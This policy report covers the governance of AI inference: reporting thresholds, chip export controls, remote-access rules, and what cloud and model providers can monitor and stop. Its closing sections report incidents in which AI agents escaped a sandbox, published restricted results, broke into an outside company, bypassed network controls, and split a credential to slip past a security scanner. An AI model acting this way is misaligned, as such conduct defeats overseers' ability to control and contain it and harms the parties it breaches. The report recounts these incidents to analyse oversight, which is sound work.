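A company that wanted to serve models could still have avoided reporting in several ways. It could have spread the same chips over three or four sites, which works well for serving. It could also have used chips that cannot train models, or built a slower network. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a serving node needs to exchange only about 1.4 million bytes per second, whereas the limit of 100 Gbit/s is 12.5 billion bytes per second. Operators who split prefill and decode between nodes need more bandwidth, but many could probably have stayed under the limit.

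Even if a cluster met the test, the government would have learned little about serving from the cluster report, because it did not have to include which models ran there or for whom. In his earlier paper on hardware, Ansari writes that the order showed governments could administer this kind of reporting, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies had reason to mislead.

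### Triggers and reach compared

| Rule | Trigger | What it requires during serving or internal use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10²⁵ training FLOP, or designation, plus placing on the EU market | Continuous risk assessment, incident reports, security of the model and its infrastructure | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
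| EU AI Act, transparency | Offering certain AI systems, whatever their compute | Telling users they are dealing with AI, marking synthetic content | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
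| FRONTIER Act | Duties vary with developer size | Incident reports, audits, rules on recursive self-improvement | Bill, under revision |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Capabilities, as judged by the Commerce Department | Incident reports within seven days | Bill, introduced June 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second on one site, with fast networking | Location and capacity of the cluster | Revoked January 2025 |

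As Ansari says, no law in the table adds up the compute used to serve customers and imposes duties above a set amount. But the EU's threshold regime plainly attaches an obligation to inference, although he writes that no existing threshold regime does. His own earlier paper lists serious incident reporting among the duties that follow from crossing 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU also counts the inference that produces private training data toward its threshold.

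The distinction affects what a legislator should change. The EU already has duties covering the use of models above the threshold, but they need to be specific enough to check. Duties that apply only above the threshold do not cover a model below it that gains dangerous abilities from long inference. Covering such a model requires another trigger, such as the EU's power of designation or Moran's capability test. To reach companies that host other developers' models, legislators would have to change who bears the duties.

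### Enforcement so far

Companies may not file the incident reports a statute requires, so the wording alone does not show how closely governments oversee serving. The best early evidence comes from the EU. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It reports that one group of requests covered security, external testing and how companies monitor their models after public release, so the Commission evidently believes its powers extend to serving.

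*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the models itself and eventually impose fines or remove a model from the market. In late November it was still gathering information.

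These inquiries depend heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, objected that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Even an honest developer can report only the incidents it notices. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

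## The record of export controls and cloud-access rules

US export controls require a licence to ship a powerful enough chip to China, whatever the buyer intends to run on it, so they do not rely on what AI developers disclose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, has applied them to AI chips since October 2022, making them the longest real test of hardware rules that affect serving. In those four years BIS has repeatedly changed what it measures, and some chips that were bad for training under its rules were very good for serving.

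### What makes a chip controlled

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met both of two thresholds. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 met both, with links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992. Nvidia responded with the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later slowed the H100's links to make the H800. It sold both modified chips legally in China for about a year.

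Slow links between chips matter much less for serving a model that fits in one server than for training one, and the A800 had the same memory bandwidth as the A100. The limit on link speed did not hinder training much either. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software designed around the slower links.

BIS dropped the link test in October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that the same rule extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. The new measure was total processing performance (TPP), which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) defines as follows:

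TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,832. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs an export licence.

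BIS also worried that buyers would assemble a lot of computing power from many small chips, so it added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Neither measure takes memory into account. A data-centre chip is controlled if it has a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

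### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, needed no licence under the 2023 criteria because its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 line and its area of 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and faster memory (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35). It also kept the H100's link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, since BIS no longer limited the speed of links between chips.

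Because decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, its upper limit is easy to calculate:

Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For a model with 70 gigabytes of active weights, answering one user at a time:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 48 tokens per second |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 57 tokens per second |
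| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 69 tokens per second |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s | 114 tokens per second |

Real speeds are lower, because the chip must also read the KV cache and loses some time to overhead. But the ranking is correct, and by these calculated speeds the export chip is 19% faster than the chip it was supposed to be a weak substitute for.

The H20's lead can grow when a chip serves several users at once. Suppose each conversation's cache takes up one gigabyte. After loading the weights, an H100 has room for 10 conversations and an H20 has room for 26. Either chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read everything in its memory, and each pass produces one token per conversation, so the H100 can produce at most about 420 tokens per second and the H20 about 1,080.

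This example favours the H20 because it confines the model to a single chip. A large operator spreads the weights over many chips, leaving more room on each for caches and allowing much bigger batches. If the weights take up one byte each, the H20 becomes limited by arithmetic at about 37 conversations per pass, and the H100 at about 295. The H20 is also slow at prefill. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would take it at least 4.7 seconds, against 0.7 for the H100. An operator who already splits the two phases could run prefill on a few better chips and decode on the H20s.

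The 2023 criteria worked as BIS intended for pre-training, where arithmetic matters most, but left a large gap for serving. The gap also makes reinforcement learning easier, since the chips that generate rollouts are doing decode.

BIS first restricted memory in December 2024, with a rule that placed high-bandwidth memory under export controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The rule made it harder for Chinese designers such as Huawei to buy memory for their own processors. It did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20.

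### Restricted, licensed and mostly unsold

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell H20s to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. This was apparently the first licence requirement for AI processors based on memory speed, and the public learned of it from a company notice instead of a published rule. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

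The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from licensed H20 sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025.

In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100, so it is better than the H20 at both training and serving. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. BIS would review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial as before, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Exporters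 also had to limit sales to China to half their US volume and show that the buyer would prevent unauthorised remote use.

A published rule now includes memory bandwidth, but only as a condition for easier licensing, not as a test of which chips need a licence. A new chip with the H20's arithmetic performance and twice its memory bandwidth would still not need a licence under the 2023 criteria. Only an individual notice like the one Nvidia received in April 2025 would stop its export.

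In the January rule, BIS also kept its presumption of refusing licences for Chinese companies' operations outside China. Oddly, a Chinese company could therefore hope for a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, where the US government cannot switch them off, but not in Malaysia.

Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records released by a House committee chairman in November and described by Lau and colleagues. Tencent accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. If all 880,000 had been H200s, they would have nearly doubled China's estimated stock of AI computing power at the end of 2025. None had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. It is unclear whether any arrived in between. Eastland reported in Bloomberg on 4 December that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less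 advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, though it tells investors to expect no revenue from China.

The US and Chinese governments could each block sales to China, and for most of the period at least one of them did, even though the text of the US controls in 2026 suggested that the United States had reopened the Chinese market.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could use chips without importing them. For many years BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China, but did not specify whether renting chip time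 to such a company counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review.

In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who rented enough capacity to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity check covered services on which customers can run software they choose, so it would have applied to someone who rented chips to serve a model, but probably not to someone who sent questions to a ready-made one. The reporting duty covered only training, and it rested on the executive order that President Trump revoked. Commerce had not finished the rule when President Biden left office.

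In their last week, Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a much more ambitious attempt. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes its three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could import chips freely, China and other embargoed countries could import almost none, and every other country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This was an unusual use of a training threshold because it would have limited where a company could serve a finished model, since every serving site needs a copy of the weights.

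The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. At the same time, it warned in guidance that a company might need a licence if it knew its chips would be used to train models with weapons or military-intelligence uses for Chinese-headquartered companies. It also told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The guidance focused on training and did not cover ordinary commercial inference for Chinese customers.

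A year later BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But BIS also let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had, without defining that term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

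Congress had meanwhile started on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), the Act would let BIS control remote access as well as shipments, and issue licences and penalties for remote access. The Senate had not passed its version by late November.

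### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued a rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate, and the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to ship controlled chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies to a data centre that already has the chips and later takes on such customers.

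National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the limit. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H100s would need about four and a half months to match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, so the limit is low enough to obstruct frontier training. If each chip generated only 100 tokens per second, they could generate about 6.5 billion tokens a day. That is too little for a mass-market chatbot, but enough to complete a billion-token task in under four hours.

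#### Training and inference in the text

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes no legal distinction between training and inference. Its licence test depends on how fast the chips are and where the customer has its headquarters. The summary describes the rule's aim as stopping Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models, while the background section refers to computing power that can be used for "training or running" them.

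The rule covers inference more explicitly where it deals with the companies that a data centre's customers serve. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) identifies three cases in the preamble in which a data centre renting to a non-Chinese company still needs a licence: that company may be training models for a Chinese one, taking part in the training, or merely "providing" models to it. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reads the rule similarly. If "providing" includes answering requests over the internet, a data centre in Europe could need a licence to rent chips to an American AI company that uses them to serve Chinese businesses. If it means handing over the weights, this part of the rule doesn't cover ordinary serving.

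On the broader reading, TPP is a workable unit for the dedicated clusters on which developers train models, but it suits shared services, the most common form of serving, badly. It is hard to say how much computing power each customer of a shared service receives. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a training run has 15.8 million TPP to itself, whereas a served model answers hundreds of customers' requests in the same pass through the same chips. Suppose Chinese companies send 1% of the requests to a fleet of 100,000 H100s. One could count 1,000 chips, which is above the limit, or the whole fleet, since any chip might answer them, or none, since no chip is reserved for them. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that companies will have to devise their own way of measuring, and that the rule does not settle whether to add separate Chinese customers together.

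A limit based on TPP also gives customers who rent chips for inference a reason to choose those with more memory bandwidth per unit of TPP. A Chinese company could stay just below the limit by renting either 333 B200s or 757 H200s, and the H200s would have 36% more total memory bandwidth. H20s may not count toward the limit at all, because the rule covers chips that meet the existing technical criteria and the H20 falls just below them.

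#### The exception for recommender systems

BIS does not require a licence for one kind of workload. These are commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the chips must be used for nothing else, and systems that generate text, images, software or other new content do not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is and how much computing power it gets.

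This distinction makes more sense than one between training and inference, because recommender systems need both and BIS is not worried about either in their case. But applying it depends on what the customer says it is running. A social media company with thousands of GPUs for recommendations in Malaysia could load a language model onto them overnight, and the rule has no technical test to detect the change. Katten also found that the preamble seems to give existing recommender customers only 90 days before they need a licence, which contradicts the exception.

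#### Gaps and legal doubts

The largest gap concerns chips inside the United States. National Law Review points out that these chips have not been exported, so the rule does not apply to a Chinese company that rents a cluster in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify that customer. The Remote Access Security Act could allow BIS to restrict the rental.

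The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale note that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that BIS thought it needed new powers. BIS also now maintains that a 2023 control already required a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the use. That would make some past rentals illegal, though BIS had for years let the industry believe they were legal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable".

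Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, not just apply for one. Nobody yet knows how many licences BIS will grant. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that the rule also ended the control on model weights, so US export law now puts more limits on where foreign companies rent chips and fewer on where American developers put their models.

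### The three bills

Congress may soon put parts of this into statute. Eastland reported on 4 December that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills had a good chance of passing, but none was law yet.

The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a bill to give Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licences and time to block them. A House committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The bill now proposes a ban. Eastland says it would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier about a draft, call the ban permanent. Both say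 it would also restrict remote access. The H200 is a very good chip for serving models but a generation older than Blackwell, so a ban at that level could leave licensing officials to decide whether it can be exported.

The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would apply those limits to their companies anyway if talks failed. An earlier version would have stopped ASML from servicing some machines already in Chinese factories, but the current one would require US permission instead. The bill could slow the growth of Chinese serving capacity over several years, but it would not affect chips already in use.

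Of these measures, only the Chip Security Act would give the government information about a chip after its sale. It would have Commerce require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism. The version introduced in 2025 also required exporters to report promptly to BIS if they learned that a chip was not at its declared location or that someone had tampered with the mechanism.

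Existing duties to report location are much narrower. Under the November rule, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the recipient has an American parent company, in which case the exporter must send BIS monthly reports. The reports record where the chips were sent, but BIS has to find out some other way if they are later moved. Nvidia has begun to fill this gap by contract. It said on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. Nvidia and other companies had earlier told Congress that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible.

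Knowing the location of every chip would help a great deal against smuggling. It would help less in enforcing the remote-access rule, because a customer in Beijing can use a chip that stays in Johor.

### Smuggling

If the estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024 is correct, smuggled chips were a substantial part of the country's supply. Court cases are evidence that the trade exists, but they don't establish its size. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case announced in December 2025, US prosecutors alleged that a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which is only about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

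The most important recent case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer. Lau and colleagues cite New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. Commerce said it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List. The listing is an administrative measure that restricts sales of American technology to them, not a conviction.

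Megaspeed also shows how hard it is to separate smuggling from renting. A company that runs a data centre near China can send chips across the border or rent out time on them, and until November 2026 most of the industry understood renting to be legal. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions Nvidia's B300, one of its newest chips, in a data centre used by China Telecom. Unless we know where the data centre was and who owned the chips, we can tell very little about whether they were smuggled or rented.

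### Have the controls worked?

The best evidence that export controls have constrained Chinese companies is the trouble those companies took to get around them. They probably would not have rented chips in Malaysia or paid smugglers' prices if they could have bought equally good chips at home. China still had only a small share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, although it has several of the best AI developers. Tencent's president told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, and that it would stretch its supply for inference with better software, smaller models and other chips. Tencent was treating the controlled chips as scarce and expected to economise on them in inference.

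DeepSeek's experience at most suggests the same conclusion. In February 2025, weeks after R1 made it famous, the company stopped letting customers add credit to their accounts because it was short of servers. But sudden popularity can overwhelm any company, and Anthropic also had more demand than chips in 2026, though it faced no export controls.

The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Critics can call this a poor result for four years of controls if the aim was to keep Chinese developers well behind the frontier. Defenders answer that the gap would have been smaller, or reversed, with unlimited chips. This may well be true, but nobody can check it, and the policy changed too often to show what steady controls would have done. The H20 alone was legal, restricted and licensable within 16 months of the start of large sales in 2024.

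The gap between models is also the wrong measure of how a chip shortage affects serving, because copying a released model takes no chips and running a few copies takes only a few. A shortage affects how many people a company can serve, how long its models can reason on each request, and what it charges. Nobody has published good figures on these for China, so there is the least evidence about the effect that export controls are best suited to produce.

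The strongest objection is that lost H20 orders could go to Huawei, which has already overtaken Nvidia in China. Decode is also the easier market for a weaker chipmaker to enter, since it needs fast memory more than fast arithmetic. The December 2024 memory control was therefore probably better suited to limiting Chinese serving capacity than the TPP limits were, at least until Chinese factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory themselves.

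The case against the November rule in particular is that rented chips were the ones the United States still had some control over. A data centre in Malaysia that depends on Nvidia for support and new chips can cut off a Chinese customer within hours if Washington insists. If that customer moves to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, it may have less computing power for a few years, but no American company or official will be able to see how much it uses or end the service.

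## What cloud and model providers see, record and stop

A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours once it knows which one to cut off and has a way to do so without harming everyone else. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet when the customer is training a model. When the customer is serving a model to millions of people, the model company knows much more than the cloud company and can intervene more precisely, but it is also the company a government would want to check.

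### Four jobs for a cloud company

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles in regulating AI. Providers act as securers by protecting models and data from theft, and as record keepers by storing information about who used their chips and how much. They act as verifiers by checking what customers have declared, and as enforcers by restricting customers who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding, and so do banks when they look for money laundering.

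Security is harder in serving than in training. A cloud company usually secures the buildings, the firmware, the network and the separation between customers, while each customer controls its own data and staff access. Heim and colleagues think this division of work can stop opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part, but not persistent, well-funded experts. Every serving site holds its own copy of the weights, so the risk of theft grows with the number of sites. If each of 20 sites had an independent 1% chance of losing its copy in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%.

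Record keeping is the easiest role for cloud companies because they already log usage for billing and managing their machines. Heim and colleagues want these records to show governments how companies use compute, link accounts to real legal entities, and help investigators after an accident. The number of chips a customer used and the hours they ran nearly describe a training project, but for a customer serving models they show only how big the business is, not which models it ran or who used them. In most cases, the provider would hand over the records only when a law or warrant required it.

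Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a cloud provider acting as a verifier could probably check who the customer is, what kind of job it is running and how much compute the job uses, for large jobs including large-scale inference. They did not think a provider could check finer details, such as which data a job used, without looking at the customer's code or data. A training rule mostly depends on how much compute a run used, which the cloud provider can estimate itself. A serving rule is more likely to depend on which model is running, what safeguards it has and how long it may reason, none of which a cloud provider can normally see.

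Enforcement has the same weakness. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies can easily close an account but cannot block a single model without inspecting the customer's software. If a company has rented a cluster for one training run, closing its account affects little besides that run. If a cloud company closed OpenAI's account to stop one dangerous model, it would also remove much of ChatGPT's computing capacity. Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as fines or a smaller allocation of chips, but a model company with fewer chips would choose which service to slow down.

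All four roles work best when the provider and the customer are different companies. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company with its own data centres should not escape the duties by calling its usage internal. This is sensible, since otherwise Google could avoid oversight by owning its chips. But if Google verifies its own workloads, the government is again relying on self-reporting.

### One request, five parties

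Suppose someone uses a small legal-advice company's app to ask about a dispute with a landlord. The app adds its own instructions to the question and sends both to a model company's API. A secret key sent with the request identifies the app builder's account. The model company checks the request with automated filters, groups it with other customers' requests and runs the group on chips rented from a cloud company, which may itself lease them from a smaller firm. The answer then goes back to the user through the app.

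| Party | What it normally knows | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Who leases the machines, how much power they use, which parts fail | The lease or the whole site |
| Cloud company | The model company's identity, its bill, its chips and hours, its volume of network traffic | The model company's account or some of its machines |
| Model company | The builder's account, the full text, the tools the model used, the number of tokens | One request, session, account or model |
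| App builder | Its own user's account, the question and the answer | That user or one feature of the app |
| User | The question and the answer | Their own use |

The cloud company controls the machines and could try to read their memory, but few businesses would rent from a company that did this. Some newer hardware also keeps data encrypted while the chips work on it. The model company sees the text but usually knows only who built the app, not who is using it. The app's builder may know the user but sees only what happens in its own app. If a user splits a harmful project evenly across five apps that use the same company's model, each builder sees a fifth of it. The model company receives all five parts, but under five different accounts, and the text may not show that they came from the same person.

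The chain is shorter when people use ChatGPT directly, because OpenAI is both the model company and the app builder and can link an account to every prompt sent from it. If a customer reaches Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the cloud company runs the account and may know more about the customer than Anthropic does.

If the builder downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips, no model company is involved in the request. Only the builder sees the text, and no competitor or supplier monitors what the builder does. Ansari adds that further training can remove safeguards inside a model, such as refusing dangerous requests, although a platform's outside controls can remain in place. If the builder also owns the chips, there may be no outside platform to apply those controls.

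### From a cluster contract to an API key

A company that rents 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each owes about $14.4 million a month. The cloud provider has good reason to find out who is paying, whether they can afford it and whom to call if something breaks. Know-your-customer rules would add checks on ownership, sanctions and intended use, but the provider has few customers of this size and can interview each one. The cloud-access rules that the US government proposed in 2024 and adopted in 2026 were aimed mostly at such customers.

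Opening an API account often takes little more than an email address and a payment card. The customer pays by the token, and its software may send thousands of requests without anyone watching. The billion-token task described earlier would need about $1,100 of computing, a normal bill for a small software company. Demanding a passport from everyone who spent that much would inconvenience many ordinary businesses, and a determined user could avoid the check by spending $55 on each of 20 accounts.

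Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many, and Ansari lists it among the threats from users at the inference stage. It is much less useful in training, because a developer cannot easily divide a run among unconnected accounts. At inference, a user can spread separate attempts at one hard problem across accounts, because each attempt can run independently and the user only has to pick the one that worked.

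Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to standardise and combine their reports so that a developer could not hide a large job by splitting it among providers. For training, this might mean comparing a few dozen customers, but for API accounts, rival companies would have to compare lists of millions, which would create privacy and competition problems.

A more practical approach is to keep checks light for most uses and strict for a few dangerous ones. Model companies have started doing this for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing its testing in August 2026 while it improved security. In September, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had released a safer version of its most cyber-capable model, Mythos, in June, and its head of product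 management called that release "deliberately more conservative".

These tiers bring back some of the advantages of cluster rentals, because the company deals with a small number of known customers. They also tie the identity check to what a customer can do with the model, so a user can't avoid it by buying fewer tokens. But the tiers protect the public only if the model reliably refuses everyone else. The company sets the entry conditions, and it has a commercial interest in admitting profitable customers.

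Customer checks at the model company miss the people who use its model through other companies' apps. The model company could ask each app's builder to attach a permanent code to every user, and only the builder would know who each user was. If the model company noticed that one user had sent 50,000 related requests, it could ask the builder to investigate. This seems a good compromise for honest builders, but a dishonest one could invent a new code for each request.

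### Job records and request records

A job-level record shows that a company used 5,000 chips for three weeks. Heim and colleagues note that data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR protect individuals and generally put fewer limits on information about companies. A request-level record could contain details of a tenant's dispute with a landlord, including the tenant's name, address and anything else the tenant typed. Ansari finds that the law on request-level monitoring has not kept up with the technology.

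Storing the text is also cheap. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day, at about four characters per token, produces roughly 4 terabytes of text a day, so three months of it would fit on eighteen 20-terabyte drives. A model company could therefore keep everything, and a government could order it to, because the only barriers are law, contracts and the company's own policy.

Providers could instead discard the text and keep the account, the time, the number of tokens, the model and the tools it used. This would be enough to count the people running billion-token tasks, but not to distinguish a criminal breaking into a hospital's computers from a security firm the hospital had hired to test them. Both would appear as long sessions with many tool calls.

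Automated filters can read the text and save only what looks suspicious, but they make mistakes. If an average request uses 1,000 tokens, the same service handles a billion requests a day. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand would flag a million of them daily. To keep false alarms to 1,000 a day for human reviewers, the filter could wrongly flag only one harmless request in a million.

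AI agents make the privacy problem worse, because a regulator who wants them monitored well must accept a monitor that reads a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to use a login credential after a security scanner had blocked it. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI concluded that its monitor had to follow the entire session, which for an agent may last days.

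The privacy objection is weakest for internal deployment. A model company's employees use its newest models to work on the company's own systems, and the company has far fewer employees than customers. Employees deserve some privacy too, but an employer can reasonably keep full records of what an experimental agent did with access to its network.

Thorough monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If monitoring all of that traffic added the same proportion, it would have cost about $480 million. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI's figure comes from training and evaluation,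 and short chat requests may need less scrutiny than long agent sessions.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI's records contain the best recent evidence on how quickly a company can stop inference. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. During one test, the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it, and published results it had been instructed to share only inside the company. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model.

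OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions, and built the monitor that follows a whole session. The monitor can pause the model and prompt the employee to review what happened. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It then restored limited access and, as of 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since doing so.

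This is a good example of a company withdrawing a served model and bringing it back under conditions. But OpenAI chose which incidents to replay, and OpenAI itself judged that the actions the monitor missed were all minor. When the monitor pauses a session, the employee running that session decides whether the model may continue.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters wherever the model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon reopened a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

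A cloud company could hardly have done this. OpenAI needed to know which runs could execute code, which tools each run had and where those tools could connect, and it needed to let other inference continue. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it also extended monitoring to all inference in which Astra used tools. Before July, even OpenAI had monitored only some of its inference and training with tools, so it had missed part of what its models did.

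The September pause was broader. OpenAI had given an agent in training a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access, but on 20 September the agent found a gap in the network controls and used it to question an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes the inference that resumed on 1 October as internal and reports that the new restrictions applied to research environments, not the ones customers use.

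The single run took longer to stop than it should have. Monitoring software flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An automatic shutdown did not happen, which left staff unsure whether the run should have stopped. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. At 100 tokens a second, an agent can generate 900,000 tokens in that time. In August OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

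So the firm that runs a model can stop it within hours and can choose precisely which uses to stop. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence that a firm would suspend a service with paying customers. The pauses took up its researchers' time, which the company says was costly, but suspending a popular product would also lose revenue and break customers' software.

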